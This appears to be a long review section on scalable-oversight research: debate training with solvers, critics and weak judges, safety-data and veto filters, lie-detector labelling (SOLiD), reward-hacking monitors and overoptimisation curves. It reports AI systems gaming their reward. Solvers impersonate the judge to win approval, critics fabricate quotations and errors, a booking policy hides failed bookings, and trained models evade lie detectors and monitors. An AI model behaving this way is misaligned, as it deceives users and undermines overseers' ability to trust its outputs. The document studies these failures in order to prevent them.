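Researchers first tested debate as an aid to judges, without training the debaters. They usually compared it with consultancy, which stands in for RLHF because the judge hears only from the model trying to persuade it. In many of these experiments, the experimenters assigned the consultant an answer to defend, whether right or wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that this can make consultancy look artificially bad. As a baseline, they prefer *open* consultancy, in which the consultant chooses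 the answer.

In early results, debate's advantage over consultancy depended on whether the judge could read the QuALITY passage. When only the debaters could read it, debate could beat consultancy by bringing out evidence that the judge lacked. The advantage shrank when the judge could read it too.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael (2024) used DPO to train debaters on debates that a model held with itself about two-option QuALITY questions. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training consultants, who argue without an opponent, to persuade a judge did not improve accuracy, as one would expect if persuasion favors the truth only when there is an opponent. But each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give the right one.

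### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 using mathematics problems similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below this level and soon exceeded it. Reference answers served as gold labels, but the experimenters did not use them in the debate runs or the baseline.

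Both players reason in private before writing the text that the judge sees. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$, so if six votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The critic receives the same reward for a false objection as for a true one if the votes are the same.

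The system trains each turn by holding the earlier turns fixed, sampling several versions of that turn, and continuing the debate from each one to a verdict. The policy can thus learn which of several critiques of the same solution reduces the solver's votes the most. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge sees the solution with no critique. Another run rewarded the solver for matching the reference answer, to show roughly how much the policy could learn.

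| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell and the judge grew steadily less reliable |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held and the judge stayed reliable for much longer |
| Verified answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the baseline and training on verified answers, or about 45%. The published 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's is too high, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also rests on only four debate runs and three baseline runs. Debate used a lower learning rate and half of each batch went to the critic, which further complicates the comparison.

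The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. A developer without gold labels can't tell when this happens and may train well past that point. In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline solver's answers contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

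In one problem from the baseline run, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters in order during the day, and the secretary has typed the eighth by lunch. The solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. It assumed that the ninth letter always comes next and got 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or may receive it after typing some of the others. After its calculation, the solver added remarks written as if from the critic and the judge, agreeing that the logic was sound and the case an "easy win", and the actual judge approved the answer.

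Kenton and colleagues also found that persuasion carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap in reward between training and held-out problems was much smaller with a model judge than with verified answers, particularly when they trained on only a fifth of the problems. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on a few prompts where the judge is easy to fool could teach a policy to fool it in general.

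The debate-trained solver did not develop the same hacking behaviours, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The experimenters matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training to test whether they were still improving. The critic appeared to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the solver after about 40%. Nobody has explained why the solver levelled off below the performance that training on verified answers could produce.

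### A weaker judge and misleading prompts

Debate should matter more when the judge cannot solve the problem unaided. Kenton and colleagues tested this by removing the judge's private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In the baseline, the solver hacked this weakened judge sooner than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with a critic. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the reply, probably because one critique had already kept it reliable.

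The arguments themselves got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations. The judge reached better verdicts with the reply than without it, although both players' arguments were manipulative.

In another test, the experimenters told the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its work and convince the judge of a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than without this instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak. The same recovery occurred in the baseline, so it did not depend on debate, though debate again kept the judge reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than lying about it. They also call the test mild. Early in training, the solver sometimes gave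 itself away by writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer, and a model that has learned to deceive through training might be much harder to correct.

When both players were told to mislead the weakened judge, the solver still became about as accurate as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept fabricating arithmetic errors and the judge kept believing them. The critic probably stayed dishonest because its fabrications won votes, while the solver's dishonesty lost votes and was trained away.

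### Variants that failed

Several simpler changes did no better than the baseline. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The policy hacked this judge faster than one that scored solutions individually. This result is from a preliminary run, but it matters because RLHF usually collects comparisons. In another variant, the solver had to write short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell more quickly.

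Debates that allowed a draw or used a critic that was not being trained also did no better than the baseline, and sometimes did worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

In another experiment, the critic was trained on gold labels while the solver was frozen. When rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do so accurately. When rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could therefore recognise many errors that it could not easily explain to the judge. This is evidence against the premise of debate, at least for this judge, which may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from.

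### Why critiques needed a word limit

All of these results come from debates in which the critic was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised for every word over the limit. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The collapse happens because a solver whose answers are all rejected gets no reward whether it is right or wrong, so it has nothing to learn from. The critic also benefits from going second, since it can tailor its objection to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

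The limit prevented the collapse but did not make the critic honest. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. It had learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems, for instance by asking whether the numbers had to be real. The critic behaved the same way whether its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against the solver, because the reward favoured objecting in either case. When allowed 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though accuracy stayed stable.

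Kenton and colleagues think that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless something restricts the players. A word limit is a crude restriction, because some real errors take more than 150 words to explain. The limit is also hard to set without gold labels. Without them, a developer would notice a critic that wins nearly every debate against a competent solver, but might not notice a milder imbalance that does slower damage.

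### Higher accuracy with a less reliable judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at about the same time and found that the solver improved while the critic learned to exploit the judge. Their policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and their weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. On the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, debate led to higher accuracy than training on the judge alone, but lower accuracy than training on verified answers. The judge's verdicts became far less accurate, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions.

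The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a longer version of the game, it agreed with the solver and then denounced the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond.

A solver can learn from a judge even when the judge's accuracy is low. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and after the critic's training accepts 30% and 5%. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the judge's accuracy falls from 82% to 43%. But a right answer still earns 0.25 more reward on average than a wrong one, so training still favors right answers. This difference in average reward is Youden's J, and the solver stops learning only when it reaches zero.

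Kenton and colleagues offer two related explanations for the difference between the studies. The Qwen model had nearly mastered MATH before training, both as a solver and as a critic. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

These are good reasons to be cautious about the rise in accuracy, since a model that can already solve most of the problems may improve by learning to fit its reasoning into the limit, without learning any mathematics. The same reasons explain the judge hacking less well. When most solutions are correct, a critic rarely has a valid objection to make and may learn to invent objections. But the solver in the Google DeepMind experiment was right about three times in four at its peak, so its critic usually faced a correct solution too. Shortened reasoning could also encourage bluffing, since a critic with less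 room to check a solution will find fewer real errors.

Critique length is a more direct explanation. The limit of 768 tokens allows roughly 575 words, nearly four times the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues permitted in their main runs. Without a word limit, their critic also dominated the game, even though its task was not saturated and its reasoning was not cut short. Repeating the Qwen experiment with critiques limited to 100 words, and nothing else changed, would show how much of the difference is due to length.

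The two studies also differ in their baselines. Accuracy rose in all the runs by Wells and colleagues, including those with no critic, so debate had no collapse to prevent. Their main comparison used a single random seed, and they had worked more on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Their study is weak evidence that debate beats the baseline, but fairly good evidence that a critic can learn to mislead a judge while the solver improves.

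### Selecting answers instead of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, because the solver and the critic change together. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two by selecting among samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored every pair. The researchers could then calculate which solution a solver would submit if it kept the best of $n$ attempts while the critic kept the harshest of $m$. For a solution that ranks $R$th from the bottom among $N$, the probability of selection is

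$$\left(\frac{R}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{R-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions, the top-ranked one has a 2% chance of being selected when $n$ is 1 and an 18% chance when $n$ is 10. Raising $n$ or $m$ therefore simulates stronger optimisation pressure on one player without changing the pressure on the other.

Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval made programming solutions less accurate. With a critic, it made them more accurate, and a reply from the solver raised accuracy further. On visual logic puzzles, selection raised accuracy even without a critic, and the solver's reply raised it again. On formal proofs, the critic raised accuracy but the reply lowered it. The gains on programs and puzzles were larger than those from giving the solver a matching amount of extra thinking, but on proofs the extra thinking worked better.

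In self-play, choosing the harshest critiques did not significantly change the solver's accuracy compared with using unselected critiques. According to a follow-up analysis posted with the study, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over them, which makes the scores less noisy. If this also holds in training, developers could use an ordinary prompted critic and avoid rewarding a model for attacking correct answers.

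That may still be compatible with the finding by Kenton and colleagues that critics have to learn alongside the solver, because selection is a mild form of optimisation. If a model would use a trick once in a thousand answers, only about 2% of batches of 20 will contain it, whereas training can make it more common step by step. A fixed critic may therefore cope with the tricks in 20 samples but fail against those that a solver discovers over a long training run. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the solver has begun to exploit the fixed one. The experiment also used only 28 questions, and the critic had no private reasoning, so it often raised several false objections before it found a real one.

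### When a weak judge gains from a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested the narrower question of whether a critic helps a weak judge label answers correctly, before any training on those labels. Their critic could agree with the solver. They compared debate with open consultancy on competitive programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem in both cases.

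*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports that balanced accuracy rose in three of the five pairings of models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +13.1 points |
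| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 points |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 points, not significant |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.7 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

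Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rounds added nothing. A developer who only wants better labels could therefore collect a single critique per answer.

The longer account also reports results on mathematics, where the measured benefit of debate can depend on the baseline. gpt-oss-20B did better with debate than with consultancy, but it did just as well as with debate when it saw only the solution and no further argument, so the difference arose because the consultant's advocacy misled it. The larger Qwen pairing did better with debate than with either baseline.

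Even successful judges relied heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's contribution is "rubber stamping". Rubber stamping is harmless, even useful, when the critic is trying to be accurate. But in the game that Kenton and colleagues used, the critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, so a judge that trusts the critic is easy to exploit. The conditions under which a critic improves labels may therefore be a poor guide to what happens once training starts. A commenter on the longer account objected that a critic that may agree is part of a grading system, not an opponent, and Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate is not adversarial.

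### A game that did not work in training

Critics also face a theoretical difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller claims and hide the error in one that is too hard to check. An honest opponent may know that the argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a game designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how probable each one is. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator misjudged most, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough to verify. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities, even if it cannot locate the error. Honesty is the best strategy in equilibrium, as long as arguments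 do not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* adds that the game needs this condition to be useful but not to be safe.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play a debate game between a prover and an estimator. They began with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on questions about QuALITY passages, and used larger models to verify the final claims. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers. Truthful reasoning did not emerge. They report that the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. They conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that gradient-based training does not reach.

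That conclusion is plausible in general, and theorems about ideal players reveal little about how real ones learn. But a one-billion-parameter model is a poor test of the theory, which assumes that the prover can break a true claim into valid parts. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to state a probability, and the scoring then made it look perfectly accurate. A prover that cannot construct a sound argument has no honest strategy to learn. The failure shows that the incentives alone are not enough for a weak model, but it doesn't show what a capable one would do.

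### An accurate solver, a reliable judge and an honest critic

These studies measure different kinds of success, and one can improve while another gets worse.

| | Solver's accuracy | Judge's reliability | Critic's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Not tested, because debaters had assigned sides | Rose | Half the debaters defended wrong answers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Slightly higher peak, then steady | Stayed stable for much longer | Quibbled and rarely conceded |
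| Wells and colleagues | Rose | Fell sharply | Condemned correct solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Rose on most tasks | Not the main measure | Could not concede under its prompt |
| Elasky and colleagues | No training | Rose in three pairings of five | Free to agree |

A more accurate solver gives people fewer wrong answers, which is valuable in itself. But accuracy does not measure how convincing the remaining wrong answers are, so higher accuracy alone cannot establish that debate training reduces deception.

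The judge's reliability is the measure most directly relevant to deception, but Kenton and colleagues report it as a Matthews coefficient, which does not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections. Even if they reported the two error rates separately, the rates would describe a model judge that had read a critique.

A user of the finished system sees the solver's answer without a critique. Debate training may have taught the solver to avoid claims that a critic could attack, in which case its wrong answers should also be less convincing on their own. Or it may have reinforced errors that the critic could not find, which might fool an unassisted reader more often. The qualitative evidence favours the first possibility, since the debate-trained solver stopped impersonating the judge, but nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers are without critiques. Researchers could show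 people solutions from the debate-trained and baseline policies, without critiques, and compare false positive rates on problems that both policies got wrong.

The critic's honesty matters less for a user who never reads the critique. It matters a great deal if people are the judges during training or if the developer keeps the critic to help reviewers. In either case, a critic that has learned to fabricate quotations would itself mislead raters into rejecting correct work.

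## Filters, safety data and lie detectors added to training

Myopic, hindsight and debate training change what earns a reward. A developer can instead keep rewarding immediate approval and add something that blocks or penalises bad outputs, such as examples of safe behaviour, a filter on the training data or a lie detector. These are easier to adopt because the rest of the RLHF pipeline stays the same. But they leave the original incentive in place, since an output that misleads a rater still earns approval if it gets past the filter or detector.

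### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues tried two such additions in their simulated-user environments. They first mixed safety data into every round of training. This data came from two public collections of paired replies, with the better reply in each pair used as a good example and the other as a bad one. Even when it made up 75% of the training set, the safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour.

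Adding safety data to training improved scores on the standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked, but the policy still encouraged harmful habits in therapy conversations. One likely reason is that the policy could satisfy both parts of its training by replying safely to prompts like those in the safety data and gaming feedback wherever users rewarded it.

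The second addition was a filter in which GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones, so that the policy would not learn to imitate them even if the user had rated them highly. The simplest version used a generic prompt to have GPT-4o-mini judge whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful. A second gave the veto model a set of principles to apply. A third had it rate harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. The fourth used the generic prompt but kept the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do.

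Vetoes often reduced harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best, and using the five-point scale together with negative examples did not give the benefits of both. In booking assistance, the veto stopped the policy from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to steer customers away from booking instead. This is arguably worse for oversight, because customers will eventually discover that a booking was invented but may never learn that the booking tool failed if they have lost interest in the trip.

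Williams and colleagues had not expected vetoes to work so badly. In booking assistance, the veto model had access to the failed tool calls, and its prompt gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It still passed many conversations with subtle steering, in both booking assistance and action advice.

In therapy conversations and political questions, the veto model identified most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful after training on the borderline ones that passed. As in the unfiltered runs, each round reinforced the highest-rated replies that remained, which probably pushed the policy towards replies that the filter only just allowed. Nothing stopped the policy from giving users replies that the filter would have rejected.

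### Labelling with a lie detector

A filter that reads only the text may miss the same lies that raters miss. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a procedure that also uses the model's internal activations. They call it Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). It assumes that a developer has cheap labellers, who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive labellers, who can recognise lies. The procedure has three steps:

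1. Expensive labellers mark a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a detector to tell them apart from the model's activations.
2. The detector checks every response in the main data set. Expensive labellers review the responses it flags, and cheap labellers handle the rest.
3. The resulting preferences train the policy, either through a reward model or directly with DPO.

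The detector affects the policy only through the labels. To test the procedure, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 questions, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

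The detector was trained on 5% of the examples. A fixed rule, rather than human labellers, scored the responses in the main data set: 2 points for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it caught. The Bradley-Terry formula then turned these points into preferences, so that a missed lie is preferred to a truthful response 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12% of the time. The advantage of lying is therefore an assumption of the testbed, as it was with the simulated users.

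### When lying stops paying

The points determine how good the detector has to be. Let $d$ be its true positive rate, the share of lies that it catches. If a missed lie earns $u$, a caught lie earns $c$ and the truth earns $t$, a lie earns $(1-d)u + dc$ on average. Lying stops paying when

$$d > \frac{u-t}{u-c}$$

With Cundy and Gleave's points, the threshold is (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or one third. A detector that catches half of all lies reduces the average reward for lying to 0.5, which is less than the 1 point for telling the truth. The threshold rises if raters approve of missed lies more strongly:

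| Reward for a missed lie | Detection rate at which lying stops paying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 9 | 80% |

A detector that is good enough at the start of training may not be good enough later if the policy's lies become more persuasive.

The same calculation shows why SOLiD appeals to a developer with a limited budget. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of truthful responses. Training the detector and reviewing the responses it flags takes 18,000 expensive labels. Using those labels for random checks would catch only 15% of the lies, so the model would still benefit from lying.

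The formula assumes that the detector misses lies at random. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested a similar calculation on programming problems where the policy, Qwen3-4B, could cheat. The artificial monitor was right 90% of the time and erred at random. Cheating earned 3.5 points, minus a 3-point penalty if the monitor flagged it, for an average of 0.8. Honest attempts, which succeeded about 35% of the time, earned about 1.25 on average. Performance after training was consistent with this calculation.

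Real monitors did worse than artificial ones of similar or lower accuracy because the real monitors' errors followed patterns the policy learned to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work during training.

Raising the penalty for a caught lie lowers the threshold in the formula, but it can also train the policy to evade the detector. Wong and colleagues found that monitors with more influence on the reward suppressed cheating better but made this evasion more likely. Dropping flagged outputs, as most of the vetoes do, reduced the risk for detectors that read activations, although some cheating remained. It did not help when the monitor was a language model reading the text.

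### SOLiD in practice

The main policy in Cundy and Gleave's experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive responses to 22% of the DolusChat questions before training. They trained it with DPO or with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 questions, illustrate the range of results:

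| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive responses after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, policies became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, a level far above the one-third threshold. Most of their lies escaped the detector used in training. A policy that tries many responses can learn which kinds of lie succeed, so the detector catches a smaller share of the policy's lies than of those in the original data. Meeting the one-third threshold is therefore necessary but not sufficient for honesty.

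DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. It trains on a fixed pair of responses to each question, so the model has little opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses. With GRPO, a stronger KL penalty also reduced deception, bringing it towards zero when the detector caught about 70% of lies. Both results suggest that SOLiD is safest when training does not optimize strongly for reward.

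Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model trained on the exact points, as a stand-in for a more capable one. With this reward model, GRPO needed a better detector to produce an honest policy. SOLiD might therefore fail with larger models, whose reward models should learn more precisely which lies go unnoticed.

### Larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of all responses that were deceptive and escaped the detector. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, this share fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was reliable for Llama when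 the detector caught at least 80% of lies, though the largest model had only one run per setting.

Larger reward models learned the preference for missed lies more accurately when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. Two other effects of size worked against deception. Detectors tended to improve with model size, which fits Cooney and colleagues' finding that four kinds of lie detector all became more accurate on more capable models. Larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time, often because they made things up, and the largest did so less than 20% of the time.

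The starting model's honesty therefore accounts for much of the trend. The largest Llama model seems mostly to have kept the honesty it already had. That is useful because the labels favoured every lie the detector missed, but it is weaker evidence that SOLiD could make a dishonest model honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, which gives every flagged response a low score without asking an expensive labeller. Truthful responses flagged by mistake therefore lose points too. If the detector flags a share $f$ of truthful responses, the threshold in the example rises from one third to $(1+2f)/3$, which is 40% when $f$ is 10% and 67% when $f$ is 50%. A detector that catches 99% of lies exceeds even the higher threshold. This may be why SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the standard version in one test where the false alarm rate was roughly 50%.

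False alarm rates that high occurred when the detector's training data did not match the task. At those rates, ordinary SOLiD would send so many truthful responses to expensive labellers that it would lose most of its cost advantage.

A more serious problem is that the detector missed most of the lies that models told without instructions to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues had models generate their own deceptive responses, most of them under such instructions. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. At a detection rate of 9%, a lie in the worked example earns 1.73 points on average, compared with 1 point for the truth.

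Hollinsworth and colleagues do not think this shows the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did. That is reasonable, but RLHF is most likely to reinforce subtle lies that nobody asked for. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a related weakness in some detectors, which responded to an instruction to deceive rather than to whether the model had deceived anyone. Both findings fit the earlier failure of a probe on Wen and colleagues' RLHF-trained model, although that model may not have known its answers were wrong.

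### Train on the detector or keep it as a test?

A developer with a good detector can use it to train the model, or keep it out of training and use it to check the finished model. Matt MacDermott argues for the second use in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. He compares the choice to finding a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase. If the test is a surprise, the first person to translate the phrase correctly probably speaks French. Training on the detector is like putting up a poster that announces the phrase and a large prize, because anyone can then look up the translation and a correct answer reveals almost nothing.

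The value of a surprise test still depends on its accuracy. MacDermott considers the objection that honest models may be rare and detectors weak. If 1% of candidate models are honest and honest ones are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is honest to only about 2%. If they are 20 times as likely to pass, it raises the chance to 17%. A developer who keeps retraining until some model passes the test also selects for models that fool it, though much less strongly than thousands of training updates would.

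The main argument for training on the detector is that testing alone doesn't remove the dishonesty it reveals. If a model fails, the developer has to train again, and the same approval signal may produce the same fault. A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of good behaviour, so developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold back. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that training on imperfect measures can help produce the desired behaviour, and cites the fairly good behaviour of current models as possible evidence.

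Some safety researchers call the use of a model's internals in training "the most forbidden technique", because it might teach the model to hide what it is doing. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda says he still thinks the technique could be useful enough to justify research, though he does not know whether it would do more good than harm in the most advanced models.

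In one of Wong and colleagues' environments, a medical chatbot earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Penalising outputs flagged by an activation-based detector did not reduce this sycophancy. When they lowered the detector's threshold, made the training problems easier and dropped flagged outputs instead of penalising them, sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without the partial credit, and accuracy fell only slightly. The same changes had little effect with a detector of invented facts in biographies.

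A developer can also train on one detector and test with another. Cundy and Gleave recommend this kind of additional monitoring, but it works only if the two detectors don't share weaknesses. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against a language model acting as a monitor, the monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second model of the same general kind is therefore a poor independent test. Experts who check responses against the facts would provide a better test, and they would need to sample responses that no detector had flagged.

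## Comparing procedures at equal optimisation pressure

A training procedure can seem to reduce deception because it trains the policy less. Policies usually learn to mislead their raters gradually, so lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier makes almost any procedure seem to reduce deception for a while. In the extreme case, a policy that gets no training misleads raters no more than its starting model does, but it also learns nothing.

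An experimenter can plot the false positive rate against the share of right answers as training continues, which gives a curve for each procedure. Gentler training only moves a policy more slowly along the same curve. A procedure that reduces deception produces a different curve, with fewer misled raters at the same share of right answers. To tell these cases apart, experimenters need some measure of how much optimisation pressure each run has applied to its policy.

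### Five yardsticks

Training steps are the easiest measure of optimisation pressure to count, but they differ in size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL divergence of PPO-trained policies from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If cutting the learning rate to a quarter makes each step move the policy a quarter as far, the policy will have about a sixteenth of the KL divergence after the same number of steps.

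Compute has a different flaw as a measure of optimisation pressure, because it includes work on models other than the one users will interact with. A debate run also uses compute on a critic and on a judge that reads the critiques, so at equal compute its solver gets fewer updates than the solver in a baseline run. The debate solver may mislead less simply because it had fewer updates.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model, but not in which direction. Suppose one policy learns to open every answer with "Certainly", which its starting model did 5% of the time. This harmless habit adds ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Another policy learns to encourage a dangerous habit in the 2% of users who reward it, using replies that the starting model would have written once in a thousand attempts. Averaged over all users, this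 adds 0.02 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.14 nats, so the harmless policy has moved more than twenty times as far. Farquhar and colleagues likewise object that the distance a KL penalty measures has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

Proxy reward can be a better measure of optimisation pressure than KL divergence because training raises it directly. Gao and colleagues found that two quite different optimisation methods looked much more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. But this works only if both procedures optimise the same reward. If one trains on shoppers' ratings before a purchase and the other on ratings after it, equal scores do not imply equal pressure. Proxy reward can also miss optimisation pressure in self-play, where the solver's share of the judge's votes can stay flat while the solver and critic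 both improve.

Correctness, the last measure, needs gold labels and can be the same at very different stages of training. In the baseline run by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, so the solver passed through the same accuracy twice, once while its judge was still fairly reliable and again after the solver had learned to impersonate the judge. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiments, correctness hardly changed, so it could not distinguish the first checkpoint from the last.

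### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues drew the first systematic curves of this kind in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold labels. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against these proxies, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling (drawing $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score).

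If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger $\beta$ makes the early gains erode sooner. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

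With curves of this shape, comparing procedures at a single point can be misleading. For example, two procedures might follow the best-of-$n$ formula, one with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ and the other with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.075$. At 4 nats, the first scores 1.0 and the second 0.9, so an experimenter who tested only there would choose the first. At 16 nats, the first has fallen back to 0, while the second has risen to 1.2.

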